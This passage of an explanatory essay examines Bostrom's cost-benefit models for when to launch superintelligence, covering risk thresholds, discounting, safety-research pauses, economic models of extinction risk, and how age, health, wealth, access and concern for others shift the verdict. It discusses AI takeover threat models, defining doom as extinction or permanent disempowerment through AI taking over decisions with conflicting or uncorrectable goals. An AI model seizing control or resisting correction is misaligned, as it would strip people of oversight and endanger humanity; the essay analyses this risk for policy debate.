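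Discounting future years has a much larger effect. At 3% a year, the person's 40 expected years are worth 1/(m₀ + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and the 1,400 years are worth only 32.6, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. The threshold falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. The 97% figure applies only to someone who values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

### Waiting for safer AI

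Nobody has to choose between now and never if safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year. Someone who waits t years before launch can expect this many years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the years lived while waiting. The part after it is the chance of surviving until launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the life expectancy after that. The letter r stands for the rate at which safety work lowers the risk.

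Each year of waiting brings a risk of dying of something else before launch, but it also makes the launch safer. The two effects balance when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is 19%. A person who faces a 50% risk today should wait 9.4 years, while one who faces 15% should launch immediately.

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, someone who starts at 50% needs to wait only 3.9 years for it to reach 3.4%. If it falls by just 1% a year, the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting (p*) is 69%, so the same person shouldn't wait at all. His chance of dying from ordinary causes during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk from further research. Long waits make sense when the risk is very high and falls slowly. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies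 a wait of 31 years.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3%, a doubling in the quality of life after AGI, and diminishing marginal utility. The table shows the results of his formulas for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk threshold, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
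| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing marginal utility | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting delays the launch in the second row because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring, while the nearer years that a catastrophe would destroy keep most of their value. A better life after AGI brings the launch forward because each year of waiting is spent in worse conditions.

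Discounting can also shorten the best wait. If quality of life doubles after launch, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years at the 3% rate. An impatient person wants the better life sooner, and here that outweighs his lack of interest in distant centuries. However good life after launch would be, at these rates nobody should launch immediately if the risk is above 34%, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that life.

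Diminishing marginal utility makes people more cautious. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a utility of x^0.74 for x discounted quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), based on studies of how people value length of life. On this scale, twice as many QALYs are worth only 1.67 times as much, so a 50% chance of doubling them is worth less than keeping the QALYs one already expects.

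The model probably overstates the risk of dying during a short wait. It assumes a constant risk of death that leaves people an average of 40 more years, which means 2.5% die each year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Real people's risk is low now and rises as they age. Using 0.76% in the formula for p* lowers p* from 19% to 6% when the AI risk falls by 10% a year, so many people who should launch immediately according to the model should instead wait. The correction is smaller for longer waits, because those now alive will be older, and it varies with a person's age and health.

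### A pause after AGI becomes available

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, after which they can study AGI itself and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months once AGI exists, then fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. His later models separate the time until AGI is ready from any pause before full deployment.

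The formula for p* shows why the best pause is usually short but not zero. While research is cutting the risk at a rate of 90% a year, a person with a 3% discount rate should launch only if the risk is below about 1%. Once progress slows to 2% a year, they should launch at any risk below 32%, because further waiting achieves little. The pause should therefore last about as long as the rapid progress does, which is months or a few years in most of Bostrom's scenarios. In many of them, it is also better to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, partly because that brings forward the period when safety work is most productive.

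Changes in ordinary death rates would also change the best date. If doctors were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they face in a ten-year wait today. If systems just short of AGI made war or engineered plagues more likely, waiting would be more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter.

Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows how risky a system is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20%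 one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

A pause might also never end. Under hyperbolic discounting, the kind Gooen used, a person gives imminent costs far more weight than slightly later ones, so whenever the launch date arrives, they prefer to delay again. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at the cold water every time.

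### Growth against extinction

Economists have mostly studied a different benefit, extra consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

Economists use the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, to measure how quickly the utility gained from extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total utility stays below a ceiling however much consumption grows.

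A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Jones's figure of 180 years of consumption for an average American's remaining life, spread over 40 years, makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. Suppose AI made a person permanently richer without lengthening his life. The highest risk of death worth accepting would be:

| Consumption after AI | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 34% | 17% |
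| 100 times today's | 51% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 times today's | 75% | 18% |

When θ is 2, no amount of money justifies a risk of death much above 18%, because the person already has most of the satisfaction that consumption can give him and can enjoy the rest only if he survives.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, rests on the same mechanism. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. By their definition, doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they break its probability into four steps:

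p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that initially good goals go wrong later and cannot be corrected. If each chance is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations.

Growth in their model is about 1.75% a year if people stay in charge. If AI takes over, growth could approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20% to 30% a year. They test values of θ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, which agree with most estimates from individual behaviour. At these values, their planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might do without transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. The expected gains from growth can outweigh the possible loss of humanity's future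 only when utility has no ceiling, and even then the planner would give up a remarkable amount for safety.

In the paper's utility function, consuming the bare minimum for survival has a utility of 0. When θ is 2, utility cannot exceed 1, and someone who consumes ten times the minimum is already at 0.9. Unlimited wealth could therefore add at most 0.1, which justifies a risk of no more than 10%. According to the paper, θ describes how people spread consumption over time, but nobody knows whether it also describes their attitude to extinction.

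These results seem to conflict with Bostrom's because the models differ in what people gain and lose. Bostrom's people gain years of life, which give them more time to enjoy things, so the benefit is not subject to the same ceiling. Jones reports a similar finding from his 2024 paper, in which relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. In a catastrophe, Bostrom's average person loses 40 years of life, whereas Growiec and Prettner's planner loses a human future that would otherwise have continued indefinitely.

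### Paying for safety

A person who would accept a large risk rather than go without AI still has a strong reason to reduce that risk. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, each percentage point of catastrophe probability lowers life expectancy by 14 years. Jones's 2025 model of safety spending assumes that AI will arrive. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the average yearly output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

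In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With θ at 2, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, usually because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

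The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation of life. With annual output of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of output for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. That spending removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000, and even removing all of it would be worth only $100,000. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. His simulations do the same, so their average is probably too high as well.

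The case for some spending doesn't depend on the model. One per cent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Estimates of the value of a life don't show whether safety research could reduce the risk that cheaply.

A selfish individual may still do nothing. Gooen wrote *Critique my Model* partly to find out whether purely selfish people should work on AI safety, and was left unsure. One person's year of hard work barely changes the odds, so she may lose more than she gains. Jones's answer applies to a society in which everybody pays. Each person's spending also protects everyone else, so people who care only about themselves will spend too little.

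### Would people really gain 1,400 years?

Critics of Bostrom's paper called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. One reader claimed that assuming a million or a billion years would have led him to recommend launching immediately in all but extreme cases. In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. But he denied that his fuller models would lead to that recommendation in all such cases, even if people could live for a billion years.

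The formulas support his claim. In the model without discounting, when the risk falls by 10% a year, p* would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2% if people never died after a successful launch. A person who dies while waiting loses the same prize as one whom AI kills, so once the prize is large, its size hardly affects the best launch date. But if the prize were much smaller, at 60 years of life, p* would be 6%.

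Whether a given person would receive the treatment at all matters more. Bostrom assumes that everyone would, but an owner or government might restrict it, or it might cost too much. Suppose that after a successful launch a person has a 10% chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise lives her ordinary 40. She then gets 176 years on average from a successful launch, and the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, it falls to 25%. At a 3% discount rate, the threshold is only 7% even with the 10% chance. Gooen had already listed the goodwill of whoever controls the AGI as one of the conditions for a good outcome.

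Ordinary medicine might also lengthen lives without AGI. If people could expect 100 more years without superintelligence instead of 40, the now-or-never threshold at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 23%. Bostrom examines sharp falls in mortality as a variation on his main model, but one reader complained that he never estimates how likely they are. Others asked why he ignored preserving people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that progress in either medicine or preservation would justify a longer wait, but that very few people choose preservation and the social obstacles to it are formidable.

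### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's probability of doom refers to extinction. He notes that misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with ours, might leave some or all people alive, and he takes this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. Several readers drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that a small group controlling superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that technology able to cure every disease could also prolong suffering.

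One reply was that masters have no economic use for servants once machines do everything better. That removes the economic motive, but people have also mistreated others out of cruelty or a wish to dominate.

The effect on the estimate depends on how bad such lives could be. Adding a 1% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary life is good lowers the threshold for extinction risk only from 97% to 95%. If those years are ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 86%. If they are a hundred times as bad, the expected loss equals 1,400 years of ordinary life, as much as a certain success would bring, and launching is never worthwhile. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures, so a self-interested person who takes extreme suffering seriously can't rely on a threshold that leaves it out.

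### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom lets his probability of catastrophe stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so his rule would also justify killing 97% of humanity for certain to let the other 3% live 1,400 years. A reader who found this horrifying argued that if the massacre is indefensible, so is a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction. The massacre's survivors could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the gamble.

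Bostrom replied that the rule shows when launching raises life expectancy, and that he had not claimed a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that the rule leaves out diminishing marginal utility and the distribution of gains, which matter morally. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than letting technology progress, even when the numbers are the same, and that some egalitarians object to lotteries because the results are very unequal even though everyone has the same chance.

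The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model recommends launching after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. The distinction between killing and allowing death also helps less than it seems to, because a company that launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone is acting.

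The objection makes no difference to one self-interested person, because her own odds are the same in both cases. But the comparison does show that raising everyone's life expectancy isn't enough to justify imposing a gamble on them.

### Häggström's critique

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper as a guide to action. He finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, considers only people alive today, and he notes that some cases favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, that happens only if waiting is almost useless, with safety work lowering the risk by less than about 0.06% a year.

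His other objections are harder to answer. He doubts that people want what the model maximises. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1%. He considers it paternalism to tell them they have misunderstood their own interests, and rejects it when everyone might die as a result. Bostrom does argue that concern for relatives can favour the gamble as well as count against it, since people have parents as well as children.

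Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, because he can answer anyone who objects to the reckless advice by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. In the discussion Bostrom did say roughly this. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth examining. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly in support of going faster. The preamble to the online version is more guarded than the paper's slogans. In it Bostrom warns that judging the best date, all things considered, would mean weighing other important factors that he does not cover.

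Haggstrom's last complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. A calculation of life expectancy can't replace that consent, because a person may refuse a gamble that is in her interest.

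## Which living people should want AI sooner, and which later?

These estimates are for an average person with 40 years left to live, and few real people fit that description. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. He argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are secure and content.

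People who have few years left or whose lives are hard may have more reason to want AI sooner. Those with few years left lose less if launching advanced AI kills everyone, and they are less likely to survive a long wait for safer AI. Those whose lives are hard also have less to lose, and they gain more if AI makes life good. These effects vary greatly in strength, and some depend on who would get the new treatments AI makes possible.

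### How much life is at stake

Bostrom applies his go/no-go threshold (1 minus the ratio of years left without AI to years left with it) to the world average, but it works for any age. Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left gains if the risk is below 67% (1 − 10/30), while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25% (1 − 60/80), because she risks losing six times as many years for the same 20-year gain.

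If success instead gives everyone 1,400 years, the thresholds are 99% and 96%. Age then hardly affects whether to launch, since even 60 years is little to risk compared with gaining 1,400.

Discounting makes age matter again. The thresholds in this table come from applying Bostrom's rule to American death rates in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), and do not appear in his paper.

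| Age | Years left without AI | Threshold if success adds 20 years | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years | Same, with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.4 | 68% | 99% | 76% |
| 50 | 32.0 | 38% | 98% | 39% |
| 30 | 50.3 | 28% | 96% | 23% |

At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life have a present value of only 32.6 years. The 30-year-old's ordinary remaining years are already worth about 25, so she has little to gain. The 80-year-old has more to gain, because their ordinary remaining years are worth about 8.

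Progress in ordinary medicine would also widen the gap between young and old people's thresholds. Suppose doctors will defeat ageing in 40 years even without superintelligence, and that people alive then can expect to live 1,400 more years. At today's death rates, a 30-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving until then. She can expect to live about 1,150 more years without taking any risk with AI, so her undiscounted threshold falls from 96% to 18%. The 80-year-old has practically no chance of living another 40 years, so his threshold stays at 99%. If the breakthrough has only a 10% chance of happening, the 30-year-old's threshold is 89%.

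### Who can afford to wait

A delay that makes AI safer can benefit young people but hurt old people, who are more likely to die before the launch. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and that an 80-year-old has a 60% chance of dying during the wait, while a 30-year-old has a 2% chance. If the launch happens now, each has an 80% chance of reaching a good outcome. If it happens in ten years, the 80-year-old's chance falls to 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%, and the 30-year-old's rises to 0.98 × 0.90 = 88%.

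These death rates are close to the real ones. In the tables by Arias and colleagues, 56% of 80-year-olds (62% of men and 52% of women) and 1.6% of 30-year-olds die within ten years. With the exact figures, the chances after a wait are 39% for the 80-year-old and 89% for the 30-year-old.

Waiting improves a person's odds if their risk of dying during the wait is below 11%, because 0.89 × 0.90 is about 0.80. Americans reach that risk at about age 59, men at about 56 and women at about 62. The break-even age differs more between ethnic groups: it is about 46 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 54 for Black Americans and 67 for Asian Americans. A healthy 50-year-old in one group may therefore have reason to wait while a typical 50-year-old in another does not.

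This comparison counts only the chance of reaching a good outcome, which is reasonable if the benefit would be enormous. If the benefit is smaller, the ordinary years people enjoy while waiting also matter. If success adds just 20 years of life, the age above which people should prefer not to wait rises from 59 to about 70.

Bostrom's timing formula gives a best date for each age if we replace the average death rate with the person's own. The results below assume a risk that starts at 20% and halves every ten years, 1,400 years of life after success, and no discounting.

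| Age now | Best wait | Catastrophe probability at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 years | 5% |
| 50 | 10 years | 10% |
| 60 | 5 years | 14% |
| 70 or over | None | 20% |

The model in Bostrom's paper assumes a 2.5% yearly risk of death, which is what an American faces at about 74. The short waits in the main results therefore suit people in their seventies better than they suit most of the population. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader complained, with some exaggeration, that its real point of view was that of someone over 60 with cancer and no family.

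No single launch date is best for everyone, so any date favours some ages over others. Bostrom also points out that the launch could be delayed endlessly. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by the time the date arrives, new people with their own reasons to wait may have replaced them. In the example above, 30-year-olds want a launch in 21 years, when the risk will be about 5%, but people who are 30 by then would want to wait another 11 years or so. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

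People do not always want the timing that this calculation favours. Haggstrom, who is 58, is slightly past the break-even age for American men in the ten-year example. He still finds the case for speed abhorrent, partly because he fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, and partly because he cares about future generations.

### Illness and hardship

Serious illness affects the timing in the same way as old age. A 30-year-old with a disease that kills 60% of patients within ten years is as likely to die in that time as the 80-year-old, and has the same reason to want AI sooner. The threshold can be very high for someone close to death. A patient with one year left who would live 20 years longer with a cure gains life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 1/21, or about 95%.

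But treatments would take time to reach patients after a superintelligence is launched, and the people with the strongest reason to hurry are also the most likely to die before they benefit. Bostrom notes that medical advances from systems just short of AGI would have to go through long clinical trials and would then need more time to reach large numbers of people. Superintelligence might shorten these steps, but it probably would not eliminate them. Suppose the patient's treatment arrives three years after the launch. If her risk of dying stays constant, she has only a 5% chance of living that long, and her threshold drops from 95% to 50%.

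Hardship matters even for people who can expect to live a long time. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, one with a quality of life of 0.9 and the other 0.5, where 1 is full health and comfort. If AI succeeds, both live 20 years longer and spend all 60 years at a quality of 1. If it fails, the first person loses 36 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and the second loses 20. Launching therefore raises the first person's expected QALYs if the risk of failure is below 40%, and the second's if it is below 67%. If success instead gave each of them 1,400 years at full quality, these thresholds would be 97% and 99%, and present misery would hardly affect whether to launch. It would still affect when to launch, because waiting is harder on a miserable person.

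Sick people can have more to lose than others assume. Bostrom cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month, which means they rated their own lives at about 0.92 or higher on the QALY scale. The people who made decisions on their behalf thought the patients would give up more. When researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were willing to give up even less time.

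Bostrom uses this study against the "full cup" view, on which a person gains little from living much beyond 70. If this were true, the old would have much less reason to want an early launch, because most of the extra life that success offers would be worth little to them. He replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of pain, loneliness and declining abilities, which AI might remove. This is reasonable, but the study also weakens his claim about the sick. If very old hospital patients value their remaining time almost as much as healthy time, they have more to lose in a failed launch than an outsider would guess, and their short life expectancy is a better reason for them to want an early launch than their poor health.

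Bostrom also expects people with higher discount rates to prefer an earlier launch, but in his models this holds only if life after AGI would be much better than life now.

### Poverty and wealth

Bostrom gives two reasons why poor people should want AI sooner. They have a lower standard of living to lose, and he believes they have fewer years left on average. He notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He argues that the difference in average remaining years is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but still favours the rich.

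He gives no figure for the remaining difference, and it could easily disappear for particular countries. For the world as a whole, he subtracts median age from life expectancy. The same calculation gives 40 years both for a country with a life expectancy of 60 and a median age of 20, and for one with a life expectancy of 85 and a median age of 45. The claim is more likely to hold between rich and poor people of the same age within a single country.

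The other reason is that, because of diminishing marginal utility, a rich person should accept less danger than a poor person for the same extra income. Economists can measure this trade-off with the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. A rich person whose figure is $100 million would need $1 million to accept a 1% risk of death, ten times as much as someone at the usual American figure of $10 million. Bostrom cites the economists Hall and Jones, who found that societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less while extra years of life stay valuable.

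The next table shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that AI raises a person's consumption tenfold but doesn't lengthen his life. As before, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption to an American who consumes the average $56,000 a year, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Yearly consumption now | Highest acceptable risk of death, θ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk of death, θ = 2 |
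|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 43% | 71% |
| $56,000 | 34% | 17% |
| $560,000 | 25% | 2% |

The poorest of the three should accept the most risk on either assumption, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. When θ is 2, the formula also implies that people who consume less than about $10,000 a year have lives worse than death, which is absurd. Economists fitted these numbers to an average American, so they are a poor guide to how the world's poorest people value their lives.

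AI is also unlikely to multiply everyone's consumption by the same factor. Suppose it raises an investor's consumption from $560,000 to $5.6 million but an average worker's by only a fifth. When θ is 1, the investor should accept a risk of up to 25%, and the worker up to 4%. The rich may have more reason to accept the risk if they own most of what AI produces, even though they have less use for each extra dollar.

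The argument from diminishing returns to money also applies little to longer life. A billionaire who already has everything he wants to buy still has only a few decades to enjoy it. He would want superintelligence mostly for the extra years, and he can be fairly confident of getting life-extending treatment.

### Who gets the treatments, and when?

The age and health thresholds above mostly assume that everyone receives the treatments as soon as the launch succeeds. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader suggested that perhaps only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. World life expectancy would then rise by about four hours. Everyone else would face the risk of extinction without living longer, so they would need some other benefit, such as higher income, to make the risk worthwhile.

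Bostrom says little about how the benefits of AGI would be divided. His section on distribution is about the date of AGI, and he mentions only in passing that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might benefit more than others. The division matters because the poor should want an early launch only if they get a share of what it produces.

Suppose success offers 20 extra years of life, but a poor person has only a one-in-four chance of getting them. Her expected gain is then five years. If she has 10 years left, her threshold falls from 67% to 33% (1 − 10/15). If she has 60 years left, it falls from 25% to 8%.

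Late access harms the old far more than the young. This table shows the thresholds if success eventually offers 1,400 years of life but a person gets the treatment only after a delay. It uses American death rates and a 3% discount rate.

| Age at launch | Immediate access | Access after 10 years | Access after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76% | 54% | 7% |
| 30 | 23% | 22% | 21% |

If people could get the treatments AI makes possible immediately, an 80-year-old should accept far more risk from AI than a 30-year-old. If access took 20 years, the 30-year-old should accept more, because fewer than 4% of 80-year-olds live to 100. Bostrom treats old age and poverty as separate reasons to want AI sooner, but if poor people get the treatments late, someone who is both old and poor may have little reason to want it at all.

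New treatments can become cheap. Research and patent-protected profits often account for most of a new drug's price, while copies can be inexpensive to make. Superintelligence might also lower research and manufacturing costs. The price of HIV treatment, for example, fell quickly. Effective drug combinations became standard in rich countries in 1996 and at first cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year.

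Lower prices did not bring immediate access, however. According to the World Health Organization, only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were receiving them at the end of 2003. Coverage grew enormously over the next decade, after foreign governments and charities paid for large treatment programmes. One disease can't show how quickly a treatment for ageing would spread, and a treatment that everyone needs might attract more political support. But in this case, millions of people whom existing drugs could have saved died during the delay.

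When readers suggested developing longevity medicine without superintelligence, Bostrom replied that it would be hard to make a difference worldwide if the treatments were expensive. The same difficulty could arise after superintelligence, unless its owners or governments chose to make the treatments cheap. For an old person in a poor country, the speed of distribution could matter as much as the launch date. In the table, cutting the delay from 20 years to 10 raises the 80-year-old's threshold from 7% to 54%.

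## How does caring about others change the verdict?

The 80-year-old who loses by waiting ten years for safer AI was assumed to care only about himself. If he also cares about what other people gain and lose, he may become more or less cautious, depending on who those people are.

In that example, the wait cuts the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but lowers his own chance of reaching a good outcome from 80% to 36%. If a good outcome means 1,400 years of life, he loses 0.44 × 1,400 = 616 expected life-years by waiting, ignoring the few ordinary years he would enjoy in the meantime. He should change his mind only if other people's weighted gains exceed 616 life-years.

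### Family

Suppose he has a 30-year-old granddaughter. Waiting raises her chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 88%, which is worth 115 life-years. Even if he cares about her as much as himself, her gain doesn't outweigh his loss. He would need six such grandchildren to prefer waiting.

Her concern for him has a much larger effect. She gains 115 life-years from the wait and he loses 616, so she should prefer an immediate launch if she values a year of his life at more than 19% of a year of her own.

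Bostrom expects concern for older relatives and concern for younger ones to roughly cancel out. This is plausible for the population as a whole, but not for every family, because caring about children favours waiting, while caring about parents favours speed only once they are old enough. A 30-year-old's parents are often about 60, close to the age at which a ten-year wait makes no difference to a person's own prospects, so in this case only her grandparents give her much reason to hurry. The same wait barely changes the prospects of a 60-year-old with a small child, but the child gains nearly 140 life-years from it.

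People easily forget how slowing AI down could affect their older relatives. In an online debate, someone in their mid-twenties said that a slowdown was a great deal for them personally, since they were unlikely to die of natural causes soon. Matthew Barnett, who opposes a slowdown, asked whether they had any old relatives they cared about.

Prioritarian weighting shifts the balance towards waiting, though Bostrom considers the effect very small. If old people's interests count for more because they have less life left, their concern for their grandchildren, who benefit from delay, also counts for more.

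Children also affect how much a person loses by dying. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, calculate how steeply people should discount the future if death is the only reason to do so. Each year a person has a chance m of dying alone and a chance M of dying because humanity goes extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by

(1 − M) × (1 − m)

so the two risks have the same effect. Someone who values descendants' consumption as much as their own multiplies it by

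(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and only the extinction risk is left.

Suppose a person's yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes is 2% and the yearly risk of human extinction is 1%. A selfish person then discounts the future at about 3% a year, and the head of a family of constant size at 1%. If the ordinary risk doubles, the selfish rate rises to about 5%, but the family rate stays at 1% as long as births keep pace. If the extinction risk doubles, both rates rise by about a point. Children offset a parent's own death because they will enjoy what the parent can't, but extinction kills them too. For someone who values descendants for the genes they carry, children offset a death only partly, since a death removes a whole genome and a birth copies about half of one. A grandfather with this outlook still loses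 less than a selfish person would if he dies while the launch of advanced AI is delayed, and more if the launch fails.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will grow more impatient and therefore invest less in preventing it, unless they believe a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception is large, because hardly anyone would pay for a measure they expected to fail. The model is also purely theoretical, so it can't show whether parents worry more about extinction than childless people do.

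### Compatriots and everyone alive

For larger groups, the verdict depends on how many people are old. In the ten-year example, waiting raises a population's average chance of a good outcome if fewer than 11% of its members would die during the wait. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, or 9% to 10% over a decade, so waiting is slightly better for them on average. In Japan, where the population is much older, about 1.3% die each year, or roughly 13% over a decade, so launching immediately is better on average.

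Worldwide, the share who would die is about 8%, so waiting is better again. A Japanese woman who cares equally about everyone in Japan and about nobody abroad should want an immediate launch, but if she cares equally about everyone on Earth, she should want to wait.

These results assume that waiting halves a 20% risk. Barnett considers a pause of the same length that halves a 2% extinction risk. He estimates that 680 million people would die during the pause and assumes that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save the equivalent of 82 million people, so the pause would lead to about eight deaths for each life it saves.

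The person he was debating agreed that pausing is a mistake if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives count for nothing, but expected a larger reduction. The figure of 680 million is also an upper limit, because it assumes the treatments would reach everyone as soon as AGI arrived.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already found that a person who cares only about people now alive must weigh safety against speed. If none of them will survive to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom put this loss on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live for billions of years, they would lose far more through extinction, but also by dying of old age before the technology for such long lives arrived.

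### Future generations

People who are not yet born can't die of old age while AGI is delayed, but a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living. Concern for them therefore strengthens the case for safety far more than the case for speed, which is why selfish and altruistic people can tolerate such different risks from AGI. The 55-year-old who would switch on AGI today instead of waiting seventy years would risk quadrillions of future lives to benefit himself and others too old to wait. The forum post that describes his choice concludes that institutions that decide about AGI should consider future generations, since the living have a selfish reason to gamble.

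The difference in tolerance can also undermine safety research. For this reason, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a selfish developer will launch only if the risk is below 44%. At 60%, he does not launch, and nobody dies. If new techniques cut the risk to 20%, he launches, and humanity faces a 20% risk it would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

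The 80-year-old needs very little concern for future people to change his mind. Suppose that ten billion of them will live for 80 years each if there is no catastrophe. Cutting the catastrophe probability by ten points is worth 0.10 × 10 billion × 80 = 80 billion life-years to them. He should wait if his care weight for each future person is above

616 ÷ 80 billion ≈ 8 in a billion

Ten billion people is a little more than the number alive today, and the future could hold vastly more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

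Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion, that total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay technology by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of that value, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years.

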